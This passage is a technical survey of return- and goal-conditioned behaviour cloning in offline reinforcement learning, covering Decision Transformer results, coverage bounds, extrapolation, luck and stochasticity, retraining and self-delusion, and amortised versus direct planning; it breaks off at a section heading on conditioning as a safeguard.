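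In *When Should We Prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of the target return by removing it from the network's input. When the network was trained on mixed-quality recordings of a simulated arm moving a can, removing the target lowered the success rate from 93% to 49%. With recordings from one skilled operator, the rate hardly changed (96% and 95%), because the return labels in those recordings were all alike and gave the network no useful information.

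### When the policy achieves the return it is asked for

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when a perfect clone of this kind gets what the user asks for. They write f(s) for the return requested in state s, and make three assumptions:

- Coverage: from every starting state, at least a fraction α of the recordings achieve exactly the requested return.
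- Near-determinism: at any step, the chance that an action has something other than its usual result is at most ε.
- Consistency: the target falls by exactly the reward received, so f(s) = f(s′) + r.

If each reward is between 0 and 1 and the task lasts H steps, then

requested return − achieved return ≤ ε (1/α + 2) H²,

where both returns are averages. In a fully deterministic world, ε is zero and the policy achieves its target on average. If the user also knows the best possible return, and the recordings include it from every start, asking for it gives an optimal policy.

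When the environment is slightly random, the guarantee depends heavily on how many recordings achieve the requested return. In a ten-step task with ε = 0.1%, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10 if one recording in ten achieves it. If only one in a hundred does, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing. When the target exceeds every recorded return, α is zero and the theorem no longer applies, even in a deterministic world. The clone's formula becomes 0/0, as it does for an unseen goal.

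The bound is tight up to a constant factor, and two small examples show why it needs near-determinism. Suppose one action always returns 0.9, and another returns 1 with a 10% chance and otherwise 0. Only the second action produced a return of 1 in the data, so a clone asked for 1 always chooses it and averages 0.1. Asking for 0.9 would solve this, but sometimes no target works. Suppose a good action returns 1 with a 90% chance and a bad one with a 10% chance, and the demonstrators chose the bad one nine times out of ten. Each action then accounts for half of the recorded successes, because 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1. A clone asked for 1 therefore chooses each action half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts, although always choosing the good action would succeed in 90%.

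Coverage can also be far too sparse in an environment with no randomness. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a choice between two branches. The better branch gives a reward of 1 for each correct action and the worse one gives 0.5, but the demonstrators acted correctly only 10% of the time in the better branch and 50% of the time in the worse one. A return of 3 takes three correct actions in the better branch, which has a 0.1% chance, or six in the worse branch, which has a 1.6% chance. Asking for 3 therefore steers the clone towards the worse branch. Only a target return greater than half the number of steps steers it towards the better one, and in a 20-step task, fewer than one recording in ten billion has such a return.

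Temporal-difference learning avoids this problem because it doesn't need a recording in which someone got everything right.

The team tested this with a simulated point that moves across a plane. The recordings were random walks that drifted towards the top right, and the goal was in the centre. When the reward rose smoothly towards the goal, the return-conditioned methods did well, though not as well as implicit Q-learning. When the team surrounded the goal with a ring that subtracted a point per step, neither method achieved a positive return. A random walk that reached the goal usually spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so almost no recording had a high return.

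More data reduces the error only slowly. In the bound for finite datasets, collecting 16 times as many recordings only halves the part of the error due to limited data, and low coverage multiplies that part too.

### Past the best recorded return

The theory doesn't cover target returns above those in the data, so we have to look at how trained networks respond to them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls such a target a request to extrapolate. As the target rises, achieved returns could keep rising, level off, or fall.

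Chen and colleagues varied the target return over a wide range and found that the achieved return correlated strongly with it on every task they tried. In the Atari game Seaquest, the system also scored above the best return in its data, so they concluded that it can sometimes extrapolate.

The Seaquest result is weaker than it sounds. The main test used a target return of 1,450, described as about five times the best return in the data, so the best was about 290. Decision Transformer scored 1,129 on average, but a behavior-cloned policy with the same network and no target scored 969. Unless the published figures use different scoring scales, the cloned policy also far exceeded the best return in the data, so most of the improvement can't have come from requesting a higher return.

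Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked for expert-level returns from policies trained on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded datasets. They found that the outcome depended on the network. D4RL's "replay" datasets contain everything an agent did while learning to reach a medium level, and most of those recordings have low returns. With replay data for a simulated two-legged walker, RvS's returns followed the target up to roughly the best recorded return, then fell rapidly as the target rose further. Decision Transformer's returns levelled off instead. RvS was also stable when trained on better data for the same walker.

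On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, RvS scored −0.4 with replay data, about the same as random actions, while Decision Transformer scored 34.5.

Nguyen and colleagues suspected that Decision Transformer was stable because it receives the target and the state as separate inputs, which lets its attention layers give the target little weight. To test this, they combined the two into a single input, so that the attention layers could no longer discount the target separately. The modified system followed the target closely within the data and deteriorated quickly beyond it, just as RvS did. The original system's stability therefore seems to come from the kind of insensitivity that keeps other policies from following their goals.

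They then trained policies to level off deliberately. Their method, CWBC, has two parts:

1. The program samples recordings with high returns more often, but keeps the poor ones in the data.
2. It takes recordings in the top 5% and raises their labels by a random amount, always enough to match or exceed the best return in the data. It then trains the network to output the recorded actions for these inflated labels.

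The network learns to respond to requests for impossibly high returns by acting as in the best recordings. The average score of RvS rose from 64.6 to 76.5. Decision Transformer, which used only the first part of the method, rose from 66.7 to 71.9. The first part alone didn't prevent the fall in RvS's performance. CQL, which learns a value function, still scored higher than both, at 80.6.

Capping every request at the best recorded return would be simpler, but that cap is sometimes too high. RvS did best with a target of 80% of that return on one of the walker datasets and 100% on the other two. The right cap is hard to know without trial runs, which offline learning is supposed to avoid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes problems with targets that are too high and too low, since a low target can make the agent imitate mediocre recordings.

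Asking for a higher return than the data contain sometimes helps. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a diffusion model that predicts several future steps for a given target return. Across nine D4RL datasets, the targets that worked best were usually higher than any return in the data. This doesn't show that the policy achieves the return it is asked for.

### Whether the policy follows the target at all

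A policy can score well when asked for a high return even if the request doesn't affect its behaviour. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) proposes measuring the gap between the requested and achieved returns, and reports that the original system doesn't close it. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, ran a larger comparison on nine D4RL datasets. They raised the target in steps of 100 points of raw return, ran each policy 30 times per target, and calculated the root mean square gap in normalised scores.

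| Method | Average gap | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 | 76 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | 18.6 | – |
| QCS, which also pursues high value | 32.8 | 90 |
| QT, which also pursues high value | 34.2 | 90 |
| Q-align DT | 9.0 | 95 |

QCS and QT use a value function to push the policy towards better actions, whatever the target is. This raises their scores but makes them worse than the original system at following modest requests.

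In the HalfCheetah data from a medium-level agent, Decision Transformer scored 43 and had a gap of 29. If the targets were spread evenly from 0 to 100, a policy that always scored 43 would have a gap of about 30, and one that followed every request up to 43 and then levelled off would have a gap of about 25. The measured gap is close to the constant policy's, and Yang and Zhang's curves also show almost no response to the target. Chen and colleagues had reported a nearly perfect match between requested and achieved returns for HalfCheetah, but they used replay data and targets that stopped at about half of expert level.

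Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-align DT, adds a rule to the training: a higher target should never lead to an action with a lower estimated value. For each training example, the program shifts the target by a random amount δ and compares the two resulting actions, a and a_δ. It adds a penalty whenever the ordering is wrong, which is when

sign(δ) × [Q(s, a_δ) − Q(s, a)] < 0.

The program trains a value function, Q, alongside the policy. It also raises the targets when it updates Q, so that Q reflects better behaviour than the average recording shows.

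On the medium-level HalfCheetah data, Q-align DT scored 65, while cloning the best 10% of the recordings scored only 43. This is good evidence that a target can produce better behaviour than the recordings contain. But Q-align DT relies on temporal-difference learning, so the result doesn't support Jang's hope that supervised learning alone would be enough.

Yang and Zhang prove that, if the data cover all the available actions, the policy approaches the action with the highest Q-value as the target grows without limit. By a related theorem, raising the targets far enough during training leads to the best policy among the behaviours that the data support. Under these assumptions, a policy asked for an unattainable million points does the best it can but still falls short.

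Q-align DT follows its target return closely enough to perform a task it never trained on, running at a requested speed. HalfCheetah's reward is its forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a higher target return makes it run faster. Yang and Zhang therefore converted each requested speed into a target return. Q-align DT scored −142 on this task (higher is better), compared with −765 for Decision Transformer. A method trained on the speed task itself scored −39 when it also received short expert examples and −188 without them.

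*Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Doctor, a system that checks each action just before the agent takes it. Doctor samples several targets close to the requested one, generates an action for each, and estimates each action's value. It then takes the action whose estimated value is closest to the requested target. When the researchers removed many high-return recordings from the training data, Doctor still came closer to its targets than earlier return-conditioned systems.

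For example, if the user asks for 10 and the candidates have estimated values of 6, 7 and 8, Doctor picks the 8 and falls two points short. Pei and colleagues prove that the error depends on how close the best candidate comes to the target and how accurate the value estimates are. If the request is far above the data, there may be no close candidate and the estimates may be inaccurate, because all the nearby targets are also above the data and the value function has learned only from recorded actions.

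### Asking for a high return and a low cost

In safe offline reinforcement learning, each recorded step has a cost as well as a reward, and the user sets a limit on the total cost. A simple way to train a policy for this setting is to label each step with the return and cost that followed, then subtract each new step's reward and cost from the target return and cost limit as the robot works.

Suppose recording A has a return of 10 and a cost of 5, and recording B has a return of 4 and a cost of 1. The user asks for a return of 10 and a cost of 1. Each value appears in the data, but no recording has both. Networks that fit the recordings perfectly can respond to this request in different ways. One that relies on the requested return will copy A and exceed the cost limit by 4, one that relies on the requested cost will copy B and fall 6 short of the requested return, and one that blends the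 two actions may achieve neither target.

It is also unclear from the totals whether the request is possible. Suppose that both recordings pass through the same state halfway, and their halves look like this:

| | First half | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording A | return 2, cost 4 | return 8, cost 1 | return 10, cost 5 |
| Recording B | return 2, cost 0 | return 2, cost 1 | return 4, cost 1 |
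| B, then A | return 2, cost 0 | return 8, cost 1 | return 10, cost 1 |

The robot can meet this request by following B and then switching to A. If A had instead earned 8 points in its costly first half and 2 in its second, the totals would be the same, but no combination of halves would meet the request.

In the version shown in the table, if the policy happens to start like B, it reaches the halfway point with a remaining request of return 8 and cost 1, which matches the label on A's second half. If it starts like A, the remaining request is return 8 and cost −3. Costs are never negative, so no recording has such a label. A policy that breaks its limit can thus receive the input least like its training data when it most needs to avoid further cost.

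Part of the problem is that each recording is labelled only with the exact result it achieved. A user who sets a cost limit of 5 would also accept a cost of 1, so relabelling can treat a recording as an example of every request it satisfies.

| Request | Recordings that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Return at least 4, cost at most 1 | B |
| Return at least 4, cost at most 5 | A and B |
| Return at least 10, cost at most 5 | A |
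| Return at least 10, cost at most 1 | None |

This gives many more requests an example, but the last one still has none. The designers could decide in advance how the policy should handle it. If the limit matters most, the program could lower the requested return until some recording meets both conditions, which here means asking for 4 and copying B. The designers could also build this preference into the training, much as CWBC handles high targets, by taking recordings with low costs and raising only their return labels, while keeping the recorded actions. Given an overambitious request, the policy would then act carefully and achieve a lower return than requested. Both choices rule out combining B and A, even when the combination would have worked.

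Designers can also combine reward and cost into a single number by subtracting the cost from the reward. With one point off per unit of cost, A is worth 5, B is worth 3, and the request is worth 9, which is a target above the data. But the designers have to fix the exchange rate before training. At two points per unit, A is worth 0 and B is worth 2, so B becomes the better recording. A single total also can't enforce a limit, because enough extra reward makes up for any cost.

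Pei and colleagues tested a single target, the requested return, on EpiCare, a simulated benchmark for choosing medical treatments. Changing the requested return made the same trained policy treat patients more cautiously or more aggressively, with a trade-off between clinical benefit and the risk of adverse events. A doctor could use the requested return to choose a general level of risk. However, it doesn't set a maximum risk, so the policy can achieve the requested return and still cause more adverse events than the doctor would accept.

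A planner that searches when it receives the request, such as DiRecT, can treat the limit separately from the goal and adjust each plan until it meets the limit. A cloned policy has no such step, so if its designers want it to respect a limit that no demonstration meets, they have to add a check on its actions or train it on what to do instead.

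## When the requested outcome came from luck or from later choices

A requested outcome can appear many times in the recordings and still mislead a cloned policy. One reason is luck, which Brandfonbrener and colleagues exclude from their guarantee by requiring a nearly deterministic world. In a variant of their gamble, a safe action always returns 6, and a risky action returns 10 one time in ten and otherwise 0. The demonstrators chose each action half of the time.

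| Requested return | Share of recordings with that return | What the clone does | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | Always gambles | 1 |
| 6 | 50% | Always plays safe | 6 |
| 0 | 45% | Always gambles | 1 |

The data contain nine times as many failed gambles as successful ones, but the failures are labeled 0, so they don't affect what the clone does when asked for 10. More recordings wouldn't change these proportions. The demonstrators averaged 3.5, so the user would do better giving the policy no target.

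### Why rarer requests select more strongly for luck

The effect is usually gradual. Suppose the returns of a careful action are normally distributed with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of a reckless action are normally distributed with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 3. The demonstrators again chose each action half of the time.

| Requested return | How often the clone is reckless | Average return |
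|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21% | 5.6 |
| 8 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 9 | 88% | 4.2 |
| 10 | 99% | 4.0 |

Returns near 10 are about 28 times rarer in these data than returns near 6, and almost all of them come from reckless actions that went well. A policy asked for 10 therefore imitates those actions and gets a lower return on average than one asked for 6. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states the general rule that, in a random environment, requesting a high return favours actions with a high upper tail rather than a high average. The same selection helps when the rare outcome comes from skill, as in the key-and-door task, where Decision Transformer learned from the few random attempts that succeeded.

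Bad luck can also push a return-conditioned policy outside its data. A user might ask for a total return of 20 over two rounds of the original gamble. The agent loses the first round 90% of the time, and the target is then still 20 with one round left. No single round in the data returned more than 10.

### Asking only for outcomes the agent controls

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, worked out which outcomes a perfect clone can achieve reliably. An outcome z qualifies exactly when, at every step,

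p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = p(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, z).

In other words, if we know the history, learning that the recording ended in z must not help us predict what the environment does next. A return of 10 fails this test because the gamble succeeds 10% of the time in general, but 100% of the time in recordings that returned 10. "The agent played safe" passes because it depends only on the agent.

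Their method, ESPER, replaces each recording's return with a label that chance doesn't affect:

1. A network sorts the recordings into groups. Its training rewards groups that help predict the agent's actions and penalises groups that help a second network predict the environment's next state.
2. The program calculates the average return of each group.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned policy trains on these averages instead of the recorded returns.

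In the example, the recordings should be split into safe ones, labeled 6, and gambles, labeled 1. A request for 10 then correctly falls outside the data, because no policy averages 10.

Paster and colleagues tested ESPER on three tasks that involve chance: a small gambling problem, Connect Four against an opponent with an occasional blind spot, and a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048. The table shows the best average score for each method, out of a maximum of 1.

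| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper is inconsistent about Connect Four, but its text says that Decision Transformer averaged at most 0.2. In 2048, Decision Transformer did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 250,000, as we would expect if the problem lies in the labels.

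ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and Paster and colleagues warn that its two competing networks can be sensitive to training settings. They tested it only on returns. Averaging makes less sense for goals such as images, because the average of several images usually isn't a scene anyone wants. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) presents a related method that also conditions only on what the agent controls. This method guarantees that the policy achieves the return it is asked for, but it doesn't solve stitching.

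Luck can also come from the opponent. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (2025) points out that a high recorded return may only mean that the other player was weak. An earlier method labels each action with its return against the strongest opponent, but this label is accurate only if the game itself has no randomness.

A simpler remedy is to change what counts as success. Russo traces the failures caused by luck to a mismatch between the success criterion and what the user wants to maximise. In the gamble, the criterion is "returned 10", but the user wants a high average. Eysenbach and colleagues remove the mismatch by labelling outcomes as successes with a probability proportional to their reward. A return of 6 then counts as a success 60% of the time, and a return of 10 always does. Safe actions succeed 60% of the time and gambles 10%,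 so a policy cloned from the successes chooses the safe action six times out of seven and averages 5.3. Repeating the process on that policy's own attempts raises the average to 5.9. With this method, however, the user can no longer request a particular return.

### When the policy acts differently from the demonstrators afterwards

A clone can also misjudge an action in a world without randomness. The recordings show what followed the action when the demonstrators made the later choices, but once the clone is in use, it makes those choices itself. Using the clone therefore changes the distribution its training relied on, even if the start and the goal are familiar.

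*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2026) illustrates this with a mountain race. A runner first chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each path then forks. On the ridge, one fork leads to a fast finish, which always counts as a success, and the other ends in a chasm. In the forest, both forks lead to a slower finish, which counts as a success three times in four. The demonstrators made every choice at random.

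Half of the demonstrators who took the ridge succeeded, compared with three-quarters of those who took the forest. A clone asked for success therefore takes the ridge with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.75) = 40%. On the ridge, it always takes the right fork, because no successful recording shows the other one. It would succeed every time if it always took the ridge, but it takes the forest 60% of the time, so it succeeds in 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 85% of races.

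The clone answers the question "which action leads to success if the demonstrators choose afterwards?" The useful question is "which action leads to success if I choose afterwards?" *Incoherence* measures how far a policy's choices are from an answer to the useful question. Let Q^π(s, a) be the logarithm of the chance of success after action a if the policy π itself makes all later choices. The measure compares π with

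π^δ(a | s) ∝ exp(Q^π(s, a) / δ),

where a smaller δ favours the best action more strongly. Incoherence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trajectories of π and π^δ, and it is zero when the two policies match.

In the race with δ = 1, the clone's own chances of success are 1 on the ridge and 0.75 in the forest. The comparison policy therefore takes the ridge 1/1.75 = 57% of the time. The clone takes it 40% of the time, which gives an incoherence of about 0.06 nats. A policy that took the ridge 57% of the time would be coherent by this measure but still not optimal.

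### Retraining a model on its own attempts

One remedy is to let the clone run races, record the results and retrain it on its successes. After each round, the recorded chances of success more closely reflect the clone's own later choices.

| Round of training | Takes the ridge | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 85% |
| 2 | 47% | 87% |
| 3 | 54% | 89% |
| 10 | 90% | 97% |

Russo's result implies that with exact training for a fixed goal, no round lowers the return. Karwowski and Douglas also prove this, and they show that if the original demonstrators took every action at least occasionally, the policies approach an optimal one and the incoherence disappears in the limit.

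They also prove that retraining is equivalent to two other procedures:

- In a deterministic world, n rounds of retraining have the same effect as training once with the reward multiplied by n, for n = 2, 4, 8 and so on. With the reward expressed as the logarithm of a success chance, this raises each trajectory's chance to the power n. In the race, the forest's 0.75 becomes 0.75ⁿ, while the successful ridge route keeps its value of 1. Physicists would call this lowering the temperature.
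- Retraining is also equivalent to adding the logarithm of the current policy's action probabilities to the original reward, then conditioning on success under the new reward, and repeating. This spreads a reward that arrives only at the end over the choices that led to it. It works in random worlds too.

The temperature result means that an engineer can get a similar effect without retraining by generating several candidates and keeping the best, which moves the computation from training to use. In a random environment, the two procedures are no longer equivalent, though the difference can be small. In one example, they choose the same action with probabilities of 41.0% and 41.2%.

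Retraining can be slow when success depends on many later choices. Suppose the ridge had ten forks and any wrong turn led to a chasm. Only one random runner in 1,024 would survive it, so the first clone would take the ridge about 0.13% of the time. When it did, it would make every turn correctly, but it would still take 25 rounds before a clone took the ridge more than half the time. A value function based on the best action at each fork could learn the ridge's value from the original recordings, as in the stitching example.

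The experiments so far are small. Karwowski and Douglas used 140 randomly generated problems, all small enough to solve with tables instead of neural networks. They found that returns rose as incoherence fell over four rounds, with an average correlation of 0.98.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, had introduced the idea and tested it. They trained a Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, then asked it to win against a random opponent. Two rounds of training on its own games raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5. Their earlier measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. The theory predicts a decrease only in the limit, so this result doesn't contradict it, but doesn't give it much support either.

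### Why retraining can fail with several goals

The guarantee applies to one goal. To explain why retraining can fail with several, even with unlimited data, Eysenbach and colleagues split outcome-conditioned cloning into two steps:

averaging: β(a | s) = Σ_g β(a | s, g) p(g | s)

reweighting: π(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s) Q(s, a, g).

Here β(a | s, g) is the policy that collected the data while pursuing goal g, p(g | s) is how often it was pursuing g in state s, and Q is the value of the action for that goal. Reweighting favours actions that work, while averaging mixes in actions the agent took for other goals.

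For example, a robot slides cups across a table towards a mat or a tray, and users request each equally often. With a hard push, the cup reaches the mat 70% of the time and the tray 30%. With a soft push, it reaches the tray 40% of the time and otherwise reaches neither. The robot starts with the best policy for each goal, which is to push hard for the mat and softly for the tray.

| Round of retraining | Hard pushes when asked for the tray | Cups that reach the tray |
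|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 40% |
| 1 | 43% | 36% |
| 2 | 65% | 33% |
| 3 | 78% | 32% |
| Limit | 100% | 30% |

Averaging makes hard pushes common in the training data, and relabelling treats those that happened to reach the tray as good examples of how to get there. The soft push is only slightly better at reaching the tray, so reweighting can't make up for how common hard pushes are. Averaging does the most harm when different goals need different actions in the same state, and little harm when the goals take the robot to different parts of the table.

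A user who cares about one goal can avoid the problem by requesting only that goal when the robot collects new data. For several goals, Eysenbach and colleagues propose *normalised* cloning, which also trains a policy without a goal input, π_N(a | s), and uses it to cancel the average:

π_new(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s, g) × π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s).

The ratio of the two cloned policies is proportional to the action's value, so there is no need to train a separate value function. In the cup example, the tray policy now stays at 40%. If it started with equal numbers of hard and soft pushes, it would reach about 95% soft pushes after ten rounds.

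The method needs to know which goal the agent was pursuing in each recording. A robot that practises on request has this information, but unscripted play doesn't provide it. The proof of convergence also requires discarding any relabelled recording unless the policies for its original and new goals would have produced it with nearly the same probability. If ε is the permitted difference, the final loss is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)², or 19,800ε when γ = 0.99. If each reward is also at most 1, the largest possible return is 100, so the bound is useful only for ε below about 0.005. The team didn't discard any recordings in its main experiments.

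On a standard set of goal-reaching tasks, normalisation improved the median result by only 3%. The improvement was 149% when the team made some actions much more common in the data, and 62% when the team made some goals more common. Ordinary cloning may therefore look better on balanced benchmarks than it would in a home where most requests are for the same few things.

### Convergence when the world is nearly deterministic

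Making goals equally common doesn't guarantee success either. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022), in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, studied a method that gives the policy a goal and a number of steps, then repeatedly relabels its attempts and trains the policy to copy them. Their counterexample has two equally common goals and two actions, and each action reaches its own goal 60% of the time and the other goal 40%.

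The best policy always takes the matching action and succeeds 60% of the time. Averaging gives each action a probability of one half, and reweighting then raises the matching action's probability to 60%. The retrained policy succeeds in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of attempts, barely better than chance, and further rounds don't improve it. If each action reached its own goal 99% of the time, the retrained policy would succeed in 98.0% of attempts, close to the best possible 99%.

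Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, show that this pattern is general. In a deterministic environment, the method converges to optimal behaviour. If the environment is close enough to deterministic, performance is nearly optimal after any fixed number of rounds. A tiny change in the environment can change the policies abruptly. Near a deterministic environment this hardly affects success, but elsewhere it can affect success greatly.

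For an unlimited number of rounds, the proof needs an extra condition, such as a unique optimal policy in the states that matter. Mixing a small amount of random action into each new policy removes the need for this condition. The results assume a finite number of states, unlimited data and exact training, so they don't cover neural networks that have to generalise. Convergence in the fully general case is still an open problem.

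### A model's own actions as evidence about hidden facts

A demonstrator may also have known something that the recordings don't show. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The recordings show only the choice and the prize, so a model trained on them learns, correctly, that the box the expert opens contains the prize.

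When the model acts without the expert, it picks a box at random and predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although the real chance is one half. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if the expert had made that choice. Ortega and colleagues call this *self-delusion*.

The mistake can grow over a longer task. In one example, a slot machine has five arms. The best pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model pulls arm 3. If it treats this as an expert's choice, the odds that arm 3 is the best rather than any one of the others rise by a factor of 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm then fails to pay, the odds fall by a factor of 3. They have still doubled overall, so the model is more confident in arm 3 than it was before it pulled the arm and lost.

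In one illustrative run of 20 pulls, the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times, never tried the best one, and won five times. Two of three such runs settled mainly on a wrong arm. When the model updated its beliefs only on the payouts, all three runs found the best arm. In the notation of causal inference, the correct calculation uses P(θ | do(a)) instead of P(θ | a), where θ is the hidden fact and "do" means the model set the action itself. Choosing an action without knowing θ gives no evidence about θ, so P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ).

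A requested goal can cause the same error. Suppose the operator at the cup table could see which cups were full, but the robot's camera can't. The operator moved only empty cups fast, so every fast recording without a spill involved an empty cup. When a user asks for a fast delivery without spills, a clone treats the request as evidence that the cup is empty and moves it fast even if it is full. According to Ortega and colleagues, this is why planning by conditioning on a goal doesn't work in general. If the camera could see into the cups, the problem would largely disappear.

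The proposed remedy is to let the model act during training while an expert who knows the hidden fact says what they would have done at each step. The model learns to predict the expert's action, but the sequence continues from the model's own action. This requires an expert during training, and learning the same thing from fixed recordings was still an open problem when the remedy was proposed. If the model chooses a different action from the recorded one, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Another recording that contains the model's action can't replace it, because the hidden fact may have been different in that recording. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence would have this problem, unless the designers add assumptions about what the expert knew.

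Training on the model's own attempts can remove the delusion without an expert, but it doesn't supply the missing knowledge. Douglas and colleagues trained a model on experts opening a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The correct settings of the other five changed between games, and only the experts knew them. After further training on its own attempts, the model's delusion score, which measures its misplaced confidence that the lock would open, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its accuracy in finding the code hardly changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%.

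## Recalling actions, searching for them, and the consequences for safety

A cloned policy never checks what its action will do. It computes the action from the state and the request in a single pass, and all the work of finding out which actions suit which goals happens during training. This is *amortised optimisation*: the designers pay a large cost once and spread it over many cheap uses. *Direct optimisation* does the work when the request arrives, by comparing candidate actions and choosing the best. In symbols, with f for the trained network, φ for its parameters and L for the training loss:

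amortised: φ* = argmin_φ Σᵢ L(f_φ(sᵢ, gᵢ), aᵢ), then a = f_φ*(s, g)

direct: (a₀, …, a_H) = argmax Score(ŝ_H, g), where ŝ_H is the state that a model predicts after those actions.

Unlimited computing power would not make a planner and a cloned policy agree. The planner would find the best plan under its model, while the clone would reproduce p_D(a | s, g), the frequency of each action a in its data given state s and goal g. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and enough time, but a network that learns moves from examples needs an enormous number of games.

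An amortised system can therefore go only as far beyond its data as its network generalises. Some researchers find this reassuring because it suggests that unfamiliar behaviour will stay close to familiar behaviour, and that engineers could predict it from scaling laws, which describe how networks improve regularly with size and data. But these laws describe performance on familiar inputs, which, as noted earlier, does not reliably predict performance on new goals.

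### What a planner needs from the data

Take the agent on the number line again, which has only ever walked from 0 to goals between 1 and 10. Suppose the recordings also contain a few accidental steps of −1, each corrected at once. A model trained on single steps can learn from these that −1 lowers the position by one. Asked for −5, a planner then proceeds as follows:

1. It lists possible sequences of steps. With two actions and five steps, there are 32.
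2. The model predicts where each sequence ends.
3. The planner picks the sequence that ends nearest the goal. Only five steps of −1 end exactly at −5.
4. The agent takes the first step, observes the result and plans again.

The program uses the goal only at step 3, where it compares the goal with a predicted state, so no recording has to pair the goal −5 with an action. The data only have to show what actions do, which a robot could learn from aimless movements as well as from demonstrations.

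However, the model still has to extrapolate, because its training data contains no negative positions. If there is a wall at zero, every predicted step beyond it is wrong. Replanning after each step helps with small errors, but here it would only send the agent into the wall again.

The amount of computation also grows quickly. A goal of 20 needs 20 steps, and with two actions to choose from at each step, that gives more than a million sequences. A robot arm has far more than two. Randomness and hidden facts make the search harder still, because the planner has to consider several possible results of each action.

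### A goal state missing from the model

Sometimes the state missing from the model is the goal itself. In *Dueling World Models*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) trained planners for FourRooms, a 13 × 13 grid divided into rooms. One network compresses the picture of the grid into 64 numbers, and another predicts how those numbers change after each action. Every recorded episode ended when the agent reached the goal, so none of the 200,000 transitions started from it.

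The agent's position could be read from the compressed state to within about 0.005 of a cell for every square except the goal, where the reading was 10.5 cells off, almost the width of the grid. No imagined plan could end at the goal, so the planner never succeeded. When the researchers let the agent walk through the goal while collecting data, the success rate rose to 100% in every training run of both versions of the model.

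The usual tests did not reveal the problem because they used only states from the data. On those states, predictions of the next state, longer simulated paths and position readings were all excellent before the change. For a robot, the equivalent mistake would be to stop each recording just before the cup touches the tray.

A model can also learn to ignore actions, much as a policy can learn to ignore goals. Li and colleagues added cells that moved across the grid regardless of what the agent did. With 30 of these cells, the average distance between the model's predictions for different actions fell from about 1.28 to 0.002, making them almost identical. The training loss kept improving because the moving cells accounted for most of what the model had to predict.

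The standard planner's success rate fell to 57%. A version that predicts the action's effect separately from everything else succeeded 92–93% of the time with 10 to 60 moving cells. When the cells moved with the agent, every version dropped to 55–57%. The advantage also hasn't carried over to larger problems. In simulated continuous control, the planner missed the success criterion set in advance, even with four times the training and 32 times the planning.

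Search can make a model's errors worse because it looks for the plans the model rates most highly, including those the model overrates.

### Systems that do both

Most practical planners use learned networks to make the search feasible. *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, an online summary of the distinction, gives the Go program AlphaGo as an example. One network proposes promising moves, so the search can skip most of the others. Another estimates who is winning, so the search can stop before the end of the game. The moves the search chooses can then serve as training data for the networks.

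Doctor and DiRecT, described earlier, are also hybrids, because they check or adjust a learned model's output before the agent acts. Both can respond to a request in a way the original network would not. But Doctor's estimates are learned from recorded actions and DiRecT's dynamics model from recorded movements, so their reliability on an unfamiliar request depends on how well those learned parts generalise.

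A network might also learn to search internally. The best way to predict the moves of a player who plans ahead may be to plan ahead, so training could favour a network that does. The main argument against this is that a single pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps of search it can perform. But language models can use many passes because they feed their output back in, and they often solve harder problems when they write out the steps first. Nobody has shown that search needs a particular architecture either.

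Unfamiliar tasks are a better test of whether a network searches for actions or recalls them, because on familiar tasks it can look purposeful just by applying learned rules. A network that searches internally could find a route that none of its demonstrators took, which would extend its abilities but weaken the argument that its behaviour will stay close to its data.

### Conditioning as a safeguard

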